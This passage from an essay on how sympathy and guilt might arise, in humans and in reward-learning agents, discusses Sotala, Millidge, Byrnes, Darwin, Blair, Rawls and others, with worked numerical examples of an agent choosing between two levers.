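Kaj Sotala (2023), in *The Preference Fulfillment Hypothesis*, also thinks that sympathy builds on abilities people need anyway. People constantly simulate one another. Two people about to carry a table across a room usually each take the sensible end without discussing it, because each can tell what the other would agree to. But simulation alone doesn't make anyone kind. In Sotala's example, a servant who hates a despot still has to work out what the despot wants in order to avoid punishment.

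He hypothesises that caring about someone adds one component to the simulation, which makes it rewarding in itself to think of the other person getting what they want. For example, he has no interest in dolls, but he enjoys the thought of a friend who collected them having a new one because he can predict how pleased she will be. In the two-lever example, the agent would predict that the shock is worth −3 to its neighbour and count, say, a fifth of that as its own loss. Lever A would then be worth 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, and the agent would press B.

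Sotala's hypothesis handles differences in taste better than Millidge's. Suppose the agent hates loud music and its neighbour loves it. If the agent extends its own reward model to the neighbour, it will turn the music off out of kindness. Sotala's agent will leave it on, which is closer to sympathy. But people often do wrongly project their own feelings onto others, as in Smith's example of pity for the laughing madman, so both processes may be at work.

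Sotala's evidence is mostly introspective. He points out that holding a door for a stranger can feel good in itself, even in a city one will never visit again. This experience is common, but it doesn't show how simple the extra component is or where it came from. He accepts that evolution shaped the complicated rules for when people feel this concern and when they feel envy or fear instead. The component is also a social reward, though a simple one, because it makes the agent's reward depend on how well someone else is doing.

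A simpler theory drops even this component. Suppose an agent's thoughts feel good or bad, it chooses actions by how their imagined results feel, and it uses much of the same neural machinery to represent its own papercut and someone else's. Imagining the other's papercut will then feel bad, and the agent will try to prevent it. This is a simplified version of Millidge's theory. It assumes that the agent responds to a simulated feeling as it would to its own, which is often false. A reader of *Against empathy-by-default*, Steven Byrnes's 2024 reply to Millidge, described winning a strategy game at the last minute, vividly imagining the opponent's dismay and being delighted by it.

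### Tofu and feta

Byrnes, a researcher who studies how brain-like learning produces motives, argues that people can feel differently about similar things. Tofu and feta look alike, are both food, and can both be picked up with a fork. Yet no adult who has tasted both likes feta because they like tofu; they have a separate opinion of each. Similarly, "I am eating tofu" has a lot in common with "Ahmed is eating tofu", but only the first involves filling one's own stomach, and nobody confuses the two.

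He then applies this to the learning process. The world model has to represent the two situations differently, because I should chew if I am eating but not if Ahmed is. The reward model can use the same difference. If it predicts a reward when Ahmed eats, the prediction turns out to be wrong, because I taste nothing. After enough such errors, the reward model assigns a high value to my eating tofu and none to Ahmed's. The same argument applies to pain. If I predict pain whenever Ahmed is hurt, I will be wrong every time and will stop predicting it.

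Broekens's theory implies that this unlearning would feel unsympathetic. Suppose the agent expects nothing in particular when it sees its neighbour shocked, and assigns the sight a value of −3. The prediction error is −3, so the agent feels distress for its neighbour. A moment later the shock ends and no pain has reached the agent, so the error is 0 − (−3) = +3, and the agent feels joy at having been spared.

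Byrnes accepts that the value attached to one thing can temporarily extend to similar things. A child who loves tofu may look forward to feta until the first bite, and a baby who likes hugs may briefly enjoy seeing someone else hugged. He also accepts that thoughts about one's own happiness and another's will always share some neurons. He thinks evolved mechanisms may use this overlap to produce sympathy, but denies that the overlap produces sympathy by itself.

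The analogy is inexact because feta gives a clear result at the first bite, whereas watching a friend cry can lead to many things, including a hug, an argument or a spoiled evening. An observer might therefore need much longer to learn that the friend's tears do the observer no harm. This would delay the disappearance of sympathy but not prevent it.

### The dispute in numbers

Suppose the agent describes each situation with three features: whether the individual in it is in pain, whether that individual is the agent itself, and whether it is someone else. The agent's reward model gives each feature a weight and adds up the weights of the features that are present. The agent receives a reward of −3 when it is shocked and 0 when it is calm.

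If the agent has learned only from these two cases, the weights that fit are −3 for "pain" and 0 for "self". The feature "other" has never come up, so its weight is still 0. The model therefore predicts −3 for the neighbour's shock, which is the misgeneralisation Millidge describes. Lever A is worth 1 − 3 = −2 and lever B is worth 0.6, so the agent presses B.

Now suppose the agent also sees its neighbour both shocked and calm. Its own reward is 0 each time, and all four cases are equally common. No set of three weights can fit all four cases exactly. The weights that minimise the sum of squared errors are −1.5 for "pain", −0.75 for "self" and +0.75 for "other". The model predicts −1.5 + 0.75 = −0.75 for the neighbour's shock and +0.75 for the neighbour's calm. Lever A is therefore worth 1 − 0.75 = 0.25 and lever B is worth 0.6 + 0.75 = 1.35. The agent still presses B, despite plenty of evidence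 that its neighbour's pain doesn't affect its own reward.

The final version of the example adds a fourth feature, "pain and self", which is present only when the agent itself is in pain. A weight of −3 on this feature and 0 on the others fits all four cases exactly. The neighbour's shock is now worth 0, and the agent presses A.

| | Actual reward | Three features, own cases only | Three features, all four cases | With "pain and self", all four cases |
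|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own shock | −3 | −3 | −2.25 | −3 |
| Own calm | 0 | 0 | −0.75 | 0 |
| Neighbour's shock | 0 | −3 | −0.75 | 0 |
| Neighbour's calm | 0 | 0 | +0.75 | 0 |
| Value of lever A | | −2 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Value of lever B | | 0.6 | 1.35 | 0.6 |

Even an agent with the fourth feature would start out with some sympathy, the temporary spillover that Byrnes describes. In the agent's own cases, "pain" and "pain and self" always occur together, so if it learns from these cases first, in small steps from weights of zero, each feature gets a weight of −1.5. The neighbour's shock then has a value of −1.5, and the agent presses B. If each shock it then witnesses removes a tenth of the remaining error, the value rises above −0.4 after 13 shocks, and the agent switches to A.

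Whether sympathy lasts therefore depends on whether the agent can tell its own pain from its neighbour's, and on whether its mistakes get corrected.

### Whether the overlap can last

One reply to Byrnes is that brains have limited capacity and can't treat every state of oneself and of others separately. The calculation with three features shows that this limit could preserve some sympathy, but it would also make the agent seriously underestimate its own pain. The agent would put the difference between being shocked and being calm at 1.5 instead of 3, so it would accept a shock in return for food worth 2 and lose by it. Evolution would have strongly favoured an animal that avoided this mistake, which takes only one extra feature in the example. A real animal would also need to distinguish its own hunger, cold and every other state from those of others, but it could learn the general rule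 that rewards reach it only through its own body.

The sympathy of a limited model is also fragile, because it depends on how much of the pain in the agent's experience is its own. If the agent observes its neighbour nine times as often as it has comparable experiences itself, the weight on "pain" shrinks from −1.5 to −0.3. This is too small to outweigh the 0.4 of food at stake, so the agent presses A. Millidge suggests that larger models may have broader empathy because they generalise better, but he admits that they may also draw finer distinctions, and in this example a finer distinction ends the sympathy.

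A better reply is that the agent may never get the evidence that would correct its prediction. An agent that starts out valuing its neighbour's shock at −3 presses B, so it only sees the neighbour calm and never tests its prediction about the shock, just as the agent in the earlier example never found out that the keeper had gone. But this protects sympathy only where the agent controls everything that happens to its neighbour. Children fall no matter what their parents do. If parents learned from each fall that a child's pain brings them no pain of their own, they would soon stop caring, but in fact they go on caring.

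A stronger form of this reply starts from the needs of planning. When an agent imagines being shocked, no pain follows. If it treated this as evidence, it would soon conclude that shocks are harmless. Any agent that plans must therefore avoid correcting its reward model when an imagined event fails to hurt. If Smith was right that people respond to another's pain by imagining themselves in the same situation, that response might be exempt from correction for the same reason. But the observer also sees the real event, and can learn that seeing it is never followed by pain of its own. The exemption would have to cover what the observer sees as well as what it imagines, and planning doesn't require that.

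The brain might also correct some errors only weakly. In the discussion under *Against empathy-by-default*, Byrnes uses this to explain why adults still cringe when they see someone punched in the stomach. If a flash in the corner of the eye precedes a blow only 2% of the time, it is still worth tensing up, because about 50 needless cringes do less harm than one unprotected blow. A brain that learned quickly from false alarms would stop tensing up and be unprotected when a blow came. In the example with the fourth feature, if each witnessed shock removed only a thousandth of the error, the agent would need to see more than 1,300 shocks before it switched to lever A.

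But unlike cringing, sympathy often requires giving something up. The agent that presses B loses 0.4 of food every time. A reader of Millidge's essay argued similarly about rats that refuse to shock other rats: a useless flinch might survive evolution, but learning should remove a habit of changing one's plans to avoid the flinch. Byrnes adds that the brain uses vastly more neurons to judge whether a thought is good or bad than to decide when to cringe, so those judgements should be much better at telling similar situations apart. Weak correction therefore explains emotional contagion well, but it is a poor explanation of why an agent would help another at its own expense.

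Millidge accepts that much empathy fades with age and experience, and thinks people become used to both the pains and the pleasures of others. Byrnes suspects that people mostly learn to turn their attention away from what upsets them. Millidge replies that people would then seek out chances to share others' happiness, yet this pleasure fades too. The two explanations could be tested by making someone who has stopped reacting to suffering attend closely to a victim. This should have little effect if they have unlearned the response, but the distress should return if they have only been looking away.

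Another possibility is that the predictions are often correct. A commenter on Byrnes's essay points out that in a very social species, especially among the young, others' welfare predicts one's own. Suppose a shocked neighbour stops sharing food, which leaves the agent worse off by 0.5 on average. A perfectly accurate model will then value lever A at 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, less than lever B, and more experience will not change that. Byrnes objects that people drop childhood lessons when their circumstances change. For example, he was not allowed to drive as a child, but he started as soon as he was old enough. The commenter answers that being kind continues to benefit people in almost every environment, so adults have no reason to unlearn it.

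This may explain much everyday kindness, but it doesn't explain sympathy. If the neighbour is about to move away for good, the agent no longer loses anything by shocking it. An agent that understands this will press A, while a sympathetic one will still press B. Bain might answer that kindness, like money, can come to be valued for its own sake. But a reward learner will value kindness this way only until it notices that the benefits have stopped.

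The remaining reply is that something in the brain protects the overlap from correction. In the discussion of Millidge's essay, Byrnes suggested that the brain detects when a thought is a simulation of someone else and withholds the error signal. Millidge proposed that the signal goes to another system, which works out whether the other person is a friend or an enemy and then supplies a reward or punishment. This would explain both Darwin's observation about loved ones and the pleasure people take in an enemy's pain. But accepting it means giving up much of the original claim, because generalisation would contribute to sympathy but a built-in mechanism would determine whether the agent cares.

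Designers may have to build in much of what makes an artificial agent sympathetic. In *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026) built agents that learn a model of their own reward and apply it to what they see other agents do. Each agent trains this model only on its own experience, so the model never learns that watching others brings no reward. Every observation is also centred on the agent it belongs to, which removes the most obvious way to tell self from other. Both choices protect the overlap between self and other, but the agents use the resulting estimates only because the designers added a term to their learning rule that depends on how others are doing. Ordinary selfish learners mostly failed to cooperate in the same games, although this doesn't test Millidge's theory directly, because they had no separate reward model to generalise from.

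Other designs make a similar addition. The agents in *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (2025) judge others' situations by their own learned values, but a separate empathy term makes those judgements affect what they do. In *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* (Yoshida and Man, 2024), agents helped a partner only when its distress directly affected their own condition, not when they could merely observe it. In each case a programmer made the other's welfare matter to the agent. Animals have no programmer, so if learning alone can't preserve their sympathy, evolution must have supplied something that does.

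## Social rewards built in by evolution

Several writers think evolution supplied social rewards. On this view, the agent dislikes shocking its neighbour, just as it dislikes bitter food, because its ancestors did better if they disliked these things.

### Darwin's swallow

Darwin thought that any animal with strong social instincts would develop a conscience once it became about as intelligent as a human. By social instincts he meant enjoying the company of others, feeling some sympathy for them and wanting to help. He admitted that hunger, fear and the desire for revenge can overpower these instincts. But those feelings pass, and people find it hard to recall them vividly afterwards, whereas the social instincts are always present.

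In Darwin's view, this difference produces remorse. Suppose a man steals food because he is hungry. The memory keeps coming back, and each time he compares a faint impression of past hunger with a sympathy that is as strong as ever and with his knowledge of what others condemn. He then feels the dissatisfaction that any animal feels when something thwarts an instinct. Darwin's example is the swallow, which sometimes deserts its chicks when the urge to migrate becomes too strong. Darwin wrote that if the swallow had a human memory, it would feel "an agony of remorse" once it arrived in the south and the urge stopped, because it would keep picturing its young dying of cold and hunger.

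In the two-lever example, suppose sympathy always makes the neighbour's shock worth −0.3 to the agent. While the agent is hungry, lever A is worth 1 − 0.3 = 0.7 and the harmless lever B is worth 0.6, so it presses A. An hour later it is full, and remembered food has only a tenth of its former value. The agent now values A at 0.1 − 0.3 = −0.2 and B at 0.06, so it wishes it had pressed B. This feeling need not wear off as the agent goes over the memory, because the instinct supplies the −0.3 again each time, which it does not do for a remembered punishment.

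Darwin accepted that someone whose desire is as strong in memory as it was when he acted on it will feel no keen regret, though the thought of other people's disapproval may still make him uncomfortable. His account explains responsibility less well. If a storm had blown the swallow south, she would picture the same starving chicks and be just as miserable, but she would have nothing to feel guilty about.

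### The victim's distress as a punisher

In the 1990s, the psychologist James Blair proposed a more specific built-in reaction. Many social animals stop attacking when their opponent shows signs of submission, and Blair suggested that people have a similar response to distress, which he called the violence inhibition mechanism. As Blair, Marsh and colleagues explain in *Neuro-cognitive systems involved in morality* (2006), a sad or frightened face physically arouses the observer, attracts their attention and activates the brainstem's threat response, which usually makes them freeze. Any distress can set off the reaction, even without violence.

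When a child hits a playmate, the playmate cries, and the child finds the crying innately unpleasant. After this happens enough times, the child learns to find the thought of hitting unpleasant too. Eysenck explained conscience by the same kind of conditioning, but with a parent's scolding in place of the victim's distress. A later memory of hitting someone should be unpleasant for the same reason, and that would be at least the beginning of guilt.

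Blair argues in *Understanding the development of the psychopathic individual* that a victim's distress teaches better than physical punishment does. A smack rarely comes straight after the misdeed, and it requires a nearby adult who is willing to hit. Learners also come to fear whatever best predicts the pain, which in homes where parents hit their children is often the parent rather than the misdeed. The victim, by contrast, is there every time and reacts at once. In the two-lever example, the neighbour fills the keeper's role and is always in the room.

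Blair and Morton (1995), in *Putting cognition into sociopathy*, went further and wrote that no evidence supported the assumption that children learn morality through punishment. They cited a 1977 review by the psychologist Martin Hoffman as showing that children learn it best by paying attention to victims, and added that much of this happens among teachers and other children, away from parents. Their claim is too strong if it means that punishment can't teach restraint, since the boys Aronfreed and Reber scolded did leave the attractive toys alone. But picking up a toy hurt nobody, so those boys may have learned something more like a classroom rule than a moral one.

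People do treat the two kinds of rule differently, from a little over age three. They tend to say that hitting would be wrong even if no rule forbade it, but that talking in class would be fine if the teacher allowed it. Blair and colleagues describe a study by Smetana (1985) that used a made-up word so that nobody could have learned about the act beforehand. People judge dool like hitting if someone "has done dool" and made another person cry, but like talking in class if the teacher told the person off instead. Blair's mechanism explains this well, because victims would still cry if the rule were abolished, whereas the teacher would stop scolding.

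However, distress alone can't explain why people consider some things wrong and others merely bad. The philosopher Shaun Nichols criticised Blair's model in his 2002 paper *Norms with feeling*. He pointed out that natural disasters also cause suffering, but nobody thinks an earthquake has done wrong. Nichols argued that people also need a set of rules against harming others. Blair and colleagues replied that intention is enough to explain the difference. On their account, people call an act wrong if it arouses this aversion and they believe that the person meant to cause the harm or could have expected it. For example, a drunk driver who kills five people did not want to kill anyone, but he chose to get drunk and could have expected deaths to result.

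This reply makes Blair's model sensitive to responsibility, unlike Darwin's account, but the model now requires an understanding of other minds. It also explains judgements about other people's behaviour as well as one's own. Blair thinks children can learn that hitting is bad by watching someone else do it, but a general aversion to hitting is not yet guilt about having hit somebody.

The mechanism also depends on signs of distress. If the agent closes the shutter before it presses A, the press still feels bad at first because cries followed it in the past, but the aversion should fade once they stop. Yet people do care about victims they can't see or hear, such as the absent owner of a parked car they have scraped, so the innate reaction must be able to respond to a thought alone.

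### How an innate circuit could detect a thought about a person

Byrnes, who denies that learning produces empathy automatically, offers a detailed proposal in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024). He divides the brain into a Learning Subsystem and a Steering Subsystem. The Learning Subsystem, which includes the cortex, striatum and amygdala, acquires all its content during life. The Steering Subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains genetically specified circuits and produces the basic reward signals.

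Suppose Jun tells you that Xiu thinks you're cute, and you are delighted. Your cortex represents this news with patterns of activity it learned from experience, and no gene could have specified in advance which pattern would stand for Xiu. The difficulty is that the Steering Subsystem still has to react to the news as good.

Byrnes starts with a simpler case, the fear of spiders. He thinks the brainstem has a crude innate detector for small skittering shapes, which makes the body tense up. Elsewhere in the brain, a predictor learns which thoughts tend to come just before this reaction. It soon connects the reaction with the concept of a spider, and from then on you tense up when someone tells you there is a spider behind you. Similarly, innate detectors for faces, voices and the human gait could switch on a signal that Byrnes calls the "thinking of a conspecific" (member of the same species)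 flag. Once a predictor has learned what usually switches the flag on, thinking about an absent friend will also switch it on.

The circuit also needs a signal of how the other person feels. Byrnes supposes that another predictor learns from your own feelings, so that it signals stress to the Steering Subsystem when the concept of stress is active in your cortex. Suppose you notice your boss, Zoe, looking tense. The flag makes your brain ignore the signals from your own body for a fraction of a second. Your concepts of feeling can then match Zoe's state instead of your own, and the predictor signals stress. Because the flag is on, the Steering Subsystem treats the stress as hers.

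If the predictor learned from this moment, the lack of stress in your own body would gradually train it to stop responding to Zoe. Byrnes proposes that it learns only while your attention is on your own body. It would then never learn from watching others, so the overlap between self and other would last.

### Friends, enemies and a reward that lasts

The circuit described so far only detects what someone else feels. To explain why people care, Byrnes adds an innate variable that is positive for friends and negative for enemies. When it is positive, the other person's pleasure is rewarding and their displeasure is punishing. A negative value reverses this, which produces spite. The reaction is also stronger when more seems to be at stake. You may feel equally friendly towards a neighbour and your boss, but your boss's moods affect you more.

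If these quantities are multiplied together, the circuit can reproduce each kind of behaviour at the levers. Suppose the agent estimates that the shock is worth −3 to the neighbour, the friendship variable is +1 and the relationship's importance is 0.2. The social reward is −3 × 1 × 0.2 = −0.6, so lever A is worth 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 and the agent presses B, which is worth 0.6. If the neighbour is an enemy, with a friendship variable of −1, the shock adds 0.6 and A is worth 1.6. If the neighbour is a friend but the relationship's importance is only 0.1, A is worth 0.7 and the agent presses it despite some sympathy.

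Byrnes thinks people come to seem like friends partly because good things happen around them, as when someone feeds you when you're hungry. This would help explain why we sympathise most with those we love. It can't be the whole explanation, since a father loves his newborn daughter even though she keeps him awake and brings him no food. Byrnes expects many other innate circuits to affect how much someone seems like a friend.

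An agent could still learn to ignore its neighbour's pain if the thought of that pain brought no reward or punishment. Byrnes answers that the thought itself triggers a real reward signal. He uses the spider example again to explain why evolution would favour this. If only the sight of a spider were punishing, you would learn to close your eyes, because that would end the punishment. If believing that a spider is nearby is also punishing, you have a reason to leave the room.

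Suppose an agent has learned a value of −0.6 for the thought of its neighbour being shocked. If its reward signal is purely selfish, it will unlearn this value, as before. With Byrnes's circuit, the thought brings a reward of −0.6, so the prediction error is −0.6 − (−0.6) = 0 and the agent keeps the value. The learning rule is the same in both cases. Bain, Eysenck and Millidge try to derive guilt and sympathy from what an agent learns about its basic rewards, without changing those rewards. Byrnes also relies on reward but changes what is rewarded.

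Byrnes distinguishes rewards from desires, so the agent's kindness need not be a way of collecting rewards. A reward strengthens whatever the agent was thinking about just beforehand, and that thing then seems good in itself. If the agent was thinking that its neighbour is safe, it will come to want its neighbour to be safe, even if it doesn't know that reward signals exist. Such an agent would have no use for the shutter, although it might still learn to avoid thinking about the neighbour.

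### Four rewards from one circuit

In follow-up essays in 2025, Byrnes divided the circuit's output into four kinds of reward, based on whether the other person is a friend or an enemy and whether that person's feelings are about you.

| | Their feelings are about something else | Their feelings are about you |
|---|---|---|
| Friend or idol | Sympathy Reward: you want them to be happy and not to suffer | Approval Reward: you want them to like and admire you |
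| Enemy | Schadenfreude Reward: you want them to suffer | Provocation Reward: you want to pick fights with them |

Sympathy Reward is the simpler of the two rewards that concern friends. It makes people want to relieve suffering, but by itself it would be a poor guide to treating others well. Byrnes notes that it would favour slipping an antidepressant into an unhappy friend's drink against the friend's wishes. He thinks Approval Reward usually prevents this. He also uses Approval Reward to explain why people who have relieved someone's suffering often feel better than they did before they noticed it, since sympathy alone should only return them to how they felt before.

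According to Byrnes, the same circuit also produces the desire for approval. It responds most strongly when someone turns to look at you or tries to get your attention, and that person is usually thinking about you at the time. You are therefore rewarded mostly when people are pleased with you, and you learn to want that. Darwin also thought that caring about others' approval depends on sympathy. By contrast, Blair and colleagues propose that people follow conventions because they expect others to get angry, and that this involves a different brain system from the one that responds to distress.

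Approval Reward makes people seek credit, avoid blame and follow the norms of those they look up to. Byrnes observes, for example, that thirteen-year-olds copy seventeen-year-olds and ignore forty-year-olds. Just imagining someone's approval can also produce the reward, and Byrnes thinks this is often what we call pride. He guesses that some people imagine approval 10,000 times a day, mostly without noticing.

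### Guilt as imagined blame

Guilt can arise from the same habit. Suppose you scrape a friend's car at night and drive off. When you remember it, you also think of your friend and how she would feel about you if she knew. The circuit detects that someone you value is displeased with you and produces a negative reward. Sympathy Reward adds another negative reward when you picture her finding the scrape. Byrnes describes a similar experience. A man who mattered to him went out of his way to help him, and it turned out to be a huge waste of the man's time. Byrnes lost a lot of sleep over it, and the most painful part was imagining that the man was secretly annoyed but too nice to say so.

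This explanation deals with some of the difficulties of the earlier accounts. People blame deliberate harm more than accidents, so the imagined blame should also be worse for deliberate harm, and nobody would blame a swallow for being caught in a storm. Making amends is worthwhile because it changes how the victim feels about you. Byrnes also tentatively suggests why guilty people sometimes punish themselves. Angry people usually lose interest in revenge once the offender has suffered enough, so an offender who wants to be forgiven has a reason to suffer.

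But Byrnes's own example shows that this kind of guilt does not require fault. He says the wasted time wasn't really his fault, yet the thought of the man's annoyance was still painful. The theory also makes guilt depend on status. If you hurt your boss and a beggar equally badly, you would feel guiltier about your boss, unless you imagined someone important taking the beggar's side. This may be true of many people, but it sounds more like shame, which Darwin thought was almost entirely about the judgement of others.

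People also report guilt about things they are sure nobody will discover. When a reader raised this, Byrnes replied that a conscious belief does not immediately stop a gut reaction. If you were sitting on a sealed box with a giant spider inside, you would feel anxious even though you knew it couldn't get out. Similarly, the thought of your friend's disapproval can hurt even when you know she will never find out about her car. Darwin also observed that even when we are alone, we often think with pleasure or pain of what others think of us.

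This reply differs from Bain's idea that an old aversion outlasts the punishment. In the earlier example, an agent that kept pressing lever A without being punished gradually lost its aversion. If Byrnes is right, each imagined reproach is a new punishment, so someone who often escapes punishment by others could keep feeling guilty. He says only that the effect exists at least in the short term and may be very small.

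### What would count against the theory

It is hard to think of a kind of guilt that would refute the theory, because an imagined judge can explain so much. The same reader proposed an experiment that would vary whether anyone could discover a misdeed and whether the offender could appease the victim. Byrnes thought the likely result would fit his theory but doubted it should convince a sceptic. Similarly, he said he could explain stage fright whether anxious performers looked at the audience's eyes more or less than others did.

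The friend-or-enemy variable is flexible too. Many people feel compassion for a wounded enemy, which should be impossible if an enemy's pain is rewarding. Byrnes suggests that people can switch between seeing someone as an enemy and as a friend within a second or two, as their attention shifts. Envy is the opposite problem, because a friend's success should be pleasant. Byrnes now thinks envy is not a social instinct. If Sally is drinking juice and you can't have any, seeing her reminds you of what you are missing, just as your lunch might if the shops had run out of juice. Both answers are plausible, but the reader complained that Byrnes seemed to be adding parts to his model as he went.

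Evidence from the brain could be more decisive, but nobody has yet identified the neurons that the theory requires. Byrnes guesses that the "thinking of a conspecific" flag is in the medial preoptic hypothalamus, a region often involved in social behaviour. He expects "friend" and "enemy" to be two groups of neurons that inhibit each other, as the groups for hunger and fullness do. He suggests looking for the flag by locating an innate face detector, tracing where its signals go and studying those places one by one. He is confident about the division between learned and innate systems, but he calls his specific social circuits speculative and "oversimplified at best". He also concedes that a simpler social reward, such as the pleasure of hearing another rat's happy squeaks, could explain why rats help each other.

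### How norm enforcement could begin

People also punish those who break norms, and Byrnes originally explained this by Approval Reward too. If your friends admire honesty, criticising a liar in front of them associates you with honesty. A commenter objected that this works only if people already know that others punish what they dislike. If nobody had ever punished a liar, your friends would have no reason to think your criticism showed that you value honesty, so it would gain you no approval. Sympathy for victims might explain how people started punishing harmful acts, but it wouldn't explain why they also mock each other's clothes, which harm nobody.

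Byrnes answered with a theory in two steps. In the first, people get angry for reasons that have nothing to do with norms. Alice wants pizza, her sister Beth wants sushi, and their parents can order only one. Beth's pleading threatens to spoil Alice's evening, so Alice begins to treat Beth as an enemy and to enjoy making her suffer. In the second step, everyone notices that people get angry at behavior they dislike, so anger becomes a signal of what a person values. Carol, for example, admires Doris, who likes baggy jeans. If Carol makes fun of Ella's skinny jeans, Doris will conclude that Carol is on her side, and Carol can enjoy Doris's approval.

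The commenter found this plausible but wanted to know how the friend-or-enemy variable changes. The first step depends on that change, and Byrnes admits he hasn't worked out the details. If he is right, though, norms can spread and people can enforce them even if violations harm no one.

Approval can even make people feel guilty about failing to cause harm. Darwin retells a magistrate's story of an Aboriginal man in Western Australia whose wife had died of disease. The man believed he owed it to her to kill a woman from a distant tribe, but the magistrate threatened him with life imprisonment if he did. For months the man grew thin and couldn't rest or eat. He then disappeared for more than a year and came back in good health. His other wife said he had carried out the killing. Darwin relied only on the magistrate's account, and he described the man's suffering as remorse. The judgement of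 the man's community might explain this remorse, which sympathy can't.

Approval less easily explains why a man would refuse to kill an innocent woman when everyone he admires expects him to, or why he would feel guilty if he gave in. Byrnes thinks people who rebel against the norms around them have usually taken their norms from somewhere else, perhaps a historical figure or a film character. But the man would probably say that killing her is wrong, no matter who approves of it.

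## The view that guilt and sympathy require moral thought

Punishment and social rewards need not produce the thought that killing an innocent woman is wrong no matter who approves of it. Several philosophers hold that thoughts of this kind are part of guilt, and that sympathy also depends on how one sees the other person. If they are right, a reward learner could have all the right aversions and still lack both emotions.

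The argument for this view starts from the idea that what an emotion is about partly determines which emotion it is. A pounding heart could be part of fear, anger or excitement, and it is part of fear if the person sees something as dangerous. Because emotions are about something, they can be mistaken, unlike a stomach ache. Michael Zhao points out in *Guilt without Perceived Wrongdoing* that fear fits a rattlesnake in the wild but not a toy snake, which can't hurt anyone.

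### What a guilty person thinks

In *A Theory of Justice* (revised edition, 1999), John Rawls argued that an acceptable answer to "Why do you feel guilty?" has to mention a wrong, such as taking more than a fair share. The answer doesn't have to be true, since someone who mistakenly believes they took too much can still feel guilty. "I'm going to be punished" explains fear, and "it turned out badly for me" explains regret, but neither explains guilt. Rawls also denied that guilt is a mixture of such feelings.

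Rawls thought that guilt and shame involve much the same sensations and differ mainly in the thoughts behind them. A man who cheats may feel guilty because he has wronged people who trusted him, and ashamed because he has shown himself to be weak. He expects resentment when he feels guilty and contempt when he feels ashamed. The guilt ends when he makes amends and is forgiven, and the shame ends when he proves that he has overcome the weakness.

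This view easily explains why people make amends. Someone who thinks they have wronged their neighbour has a reason to compensate that neighbour, and hiding would not make up for the wrong. The agent with the keeper shared its food only because sharing had ended its punishments, and it would have hidden instead if hiding had ended them.

The philosopher Allan Gibbard proposed in 1990 that an act is wrong if it makes sense for the person who did it to feel guilty and for others to resent it, with a qualification for people who have an excuse. His proposal separates expecting anger from thinking that the anger is justified. A driver who brakes hard to avoid a child may expect the driver behind to be furious, and may find this unpleasant, without feeling guilty. Byrnes's theory, in which guilt comes from imagining someone's displeasure, does not easily distinguish this driver from one who brakes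 out of spite.

Gibbard defines wrongness in terms of guilt, while Rawls defines guilt in terms of wrongness, so adopting both definitions would be circular. Gibbard avoids this by identifying guilt by its role in placating others' anger. The feeling can then come before the moral judgement, which is about whether the feeling is warranted. Both philosophers still connect guilt with the idea that one has done wrong and that others are entitled to resent it.

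A stronger aversion does not supply this idea. If the penalty for pressing lever A rose from 0.5 to 50, the agent would never press it, however hungry it was, but it would be avoiding the lever much as people avoid a hot stove. Rawls described a man whose strict religious sect taught him that going to the theatre is wrong. The man no longer believes this but still says he feels guilty whenever he goes. Rawls argued that he feels only an uneasiness that resembles guilt, because he isn't going to apologise to anyone or resolve to stay away. A conscience consisting only of conditioned fear would be like this uneasiness.

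Rawls was less strict about children. He thought that a small child who loves and trusts its parents can feel "authority guilt" after disobeying them. The child shares their attitude to what it did and wants to confess and be reconciled, although it has no concept of justification and can't judge whether their rules are reasonable. He admitted that this guilt is sometimes hard to distinguish from fear of losing their love. If such a child can feel guilty, an early form of guilt may require only the child's thought that someone it trusts condemns what it did, which is close to Byrnes's theory.

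Deem and Ramsey (2016), in *The Evolutionary Puzzle of Guilt*, report that guilt appears late in childhood, with or after the ability to take responsibility for particular acts and to judge them by standards. This order fits the view that guilt requires thought but doesn't prove it, because these abilities could be part of guilt or could just make guilt easier for adults to recognise.

### Caring about someone for their own sake

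Sympathy requires a different kind of thought. In *Welfare and Rational Care* (2002), Stephen Darwall says that caring about someone means wanting their good for their sake, and that a person can want another's good without caring about them. He suggests that such a wish could arise through association alone, like the love of money.

In the two-lever example, suppose the agent's reward model gives the neighbour's pain a value of −3, so the agent presses the harmless lever B, worth 0.6. Suppose it can also have the neighbour painlessly killed, reducing its reward by 0.1. With nobody left to shock, lever A is worth 1 − 0.1 = 0.9, so the agent has the neighbour killed and presses A. A reward for the neighbour's pleasures might prevent this, but the agent would still exchange its neighbour for a happier one, because it wants less pain and more pleasure in the next compartment regardless of whose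 they are.

Darwall also notes that when someone we care about is suffering, we feel sad for them. An unmet desire for them to be well would explain only disappointment or frustration.

Elodie Malbois (2023), in *What is Sympathy?*, clarifies the difference by separating what an emotion is about from the person for whose sake we feel it. A mother boarding a plane may fear dying in a crash because her children need her, so she feels fear about herself for their sake. A man may fear that his ex-partner will get hurt while wingsuit flying, but only because he needs a babysitter that weekend. Although his fear is about someone else, he feels it for his own sake. A single number attached to the neighbour's shock doesn't represent this difference.

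Concern for someone can also conflict with what they want and feel. A severely depressed woman may want to stay in bed, even though she knows she would be better off seeing her friends. Sotala's agent, which enjoys the thought of others getting what they want, would help her stay in bed. An agent that vividly simulated her feelings would share her sense that she is worthless. Darwall thinks a sympathetic friend sees her as important even when she can't.

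Sympathetic concern requires much less thought than guilt does. A person can care about a friend without any idea of rights or wrongdoing. Darwall treats sympathetic concern as a natural psychological state that most people have, so it could have evolved. The agent needs a lasting idea of its neighbour as a particular individual whose life can go well or badly, and something that makes the agent care about that individual.

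### Guilt without a judgement of wrongdoing

When Darin Strauss was eighteen, a classmate's bicycle swerved across two lanes into the path of his car, and he hit and killed her. The police found that he was not at fault, but he felt guilty for decades. Zhao argues that he felt guilty because he had killed someone, even though he didn't believe he had done anything wrong. Survivor guilt is even harder to explain. A shipwreck survivor may feel guilty towards the passengers who drowned, despite having done nothing to cause their deaths.

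The philosopher Patricia Greenspan holds that people can feel guilty without having concluded that they did wrong. In her view, an emotion is a feeling of comfort or discomfort about an evaluative thought, and people can have such a thought without believing it. The survivor can be troubled by the thought of having wronged the dead while knowing that the thought is false. Greenspan's view also makes it easier to accept that the man at the theatre feels guilty, as he says he does.

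Zhao doubts that cases like Strauss's depend on a mistaken thought of this kind. He argues that false impressions usually persist because they come from assumptions that are mostly right. Violent motion often means danger, for example, so turbulence frightens passengers who know the plane is safe. But people are not to blame for most of the harm they cause, so an assumption that causing harm means being at fault would usually be wrong.

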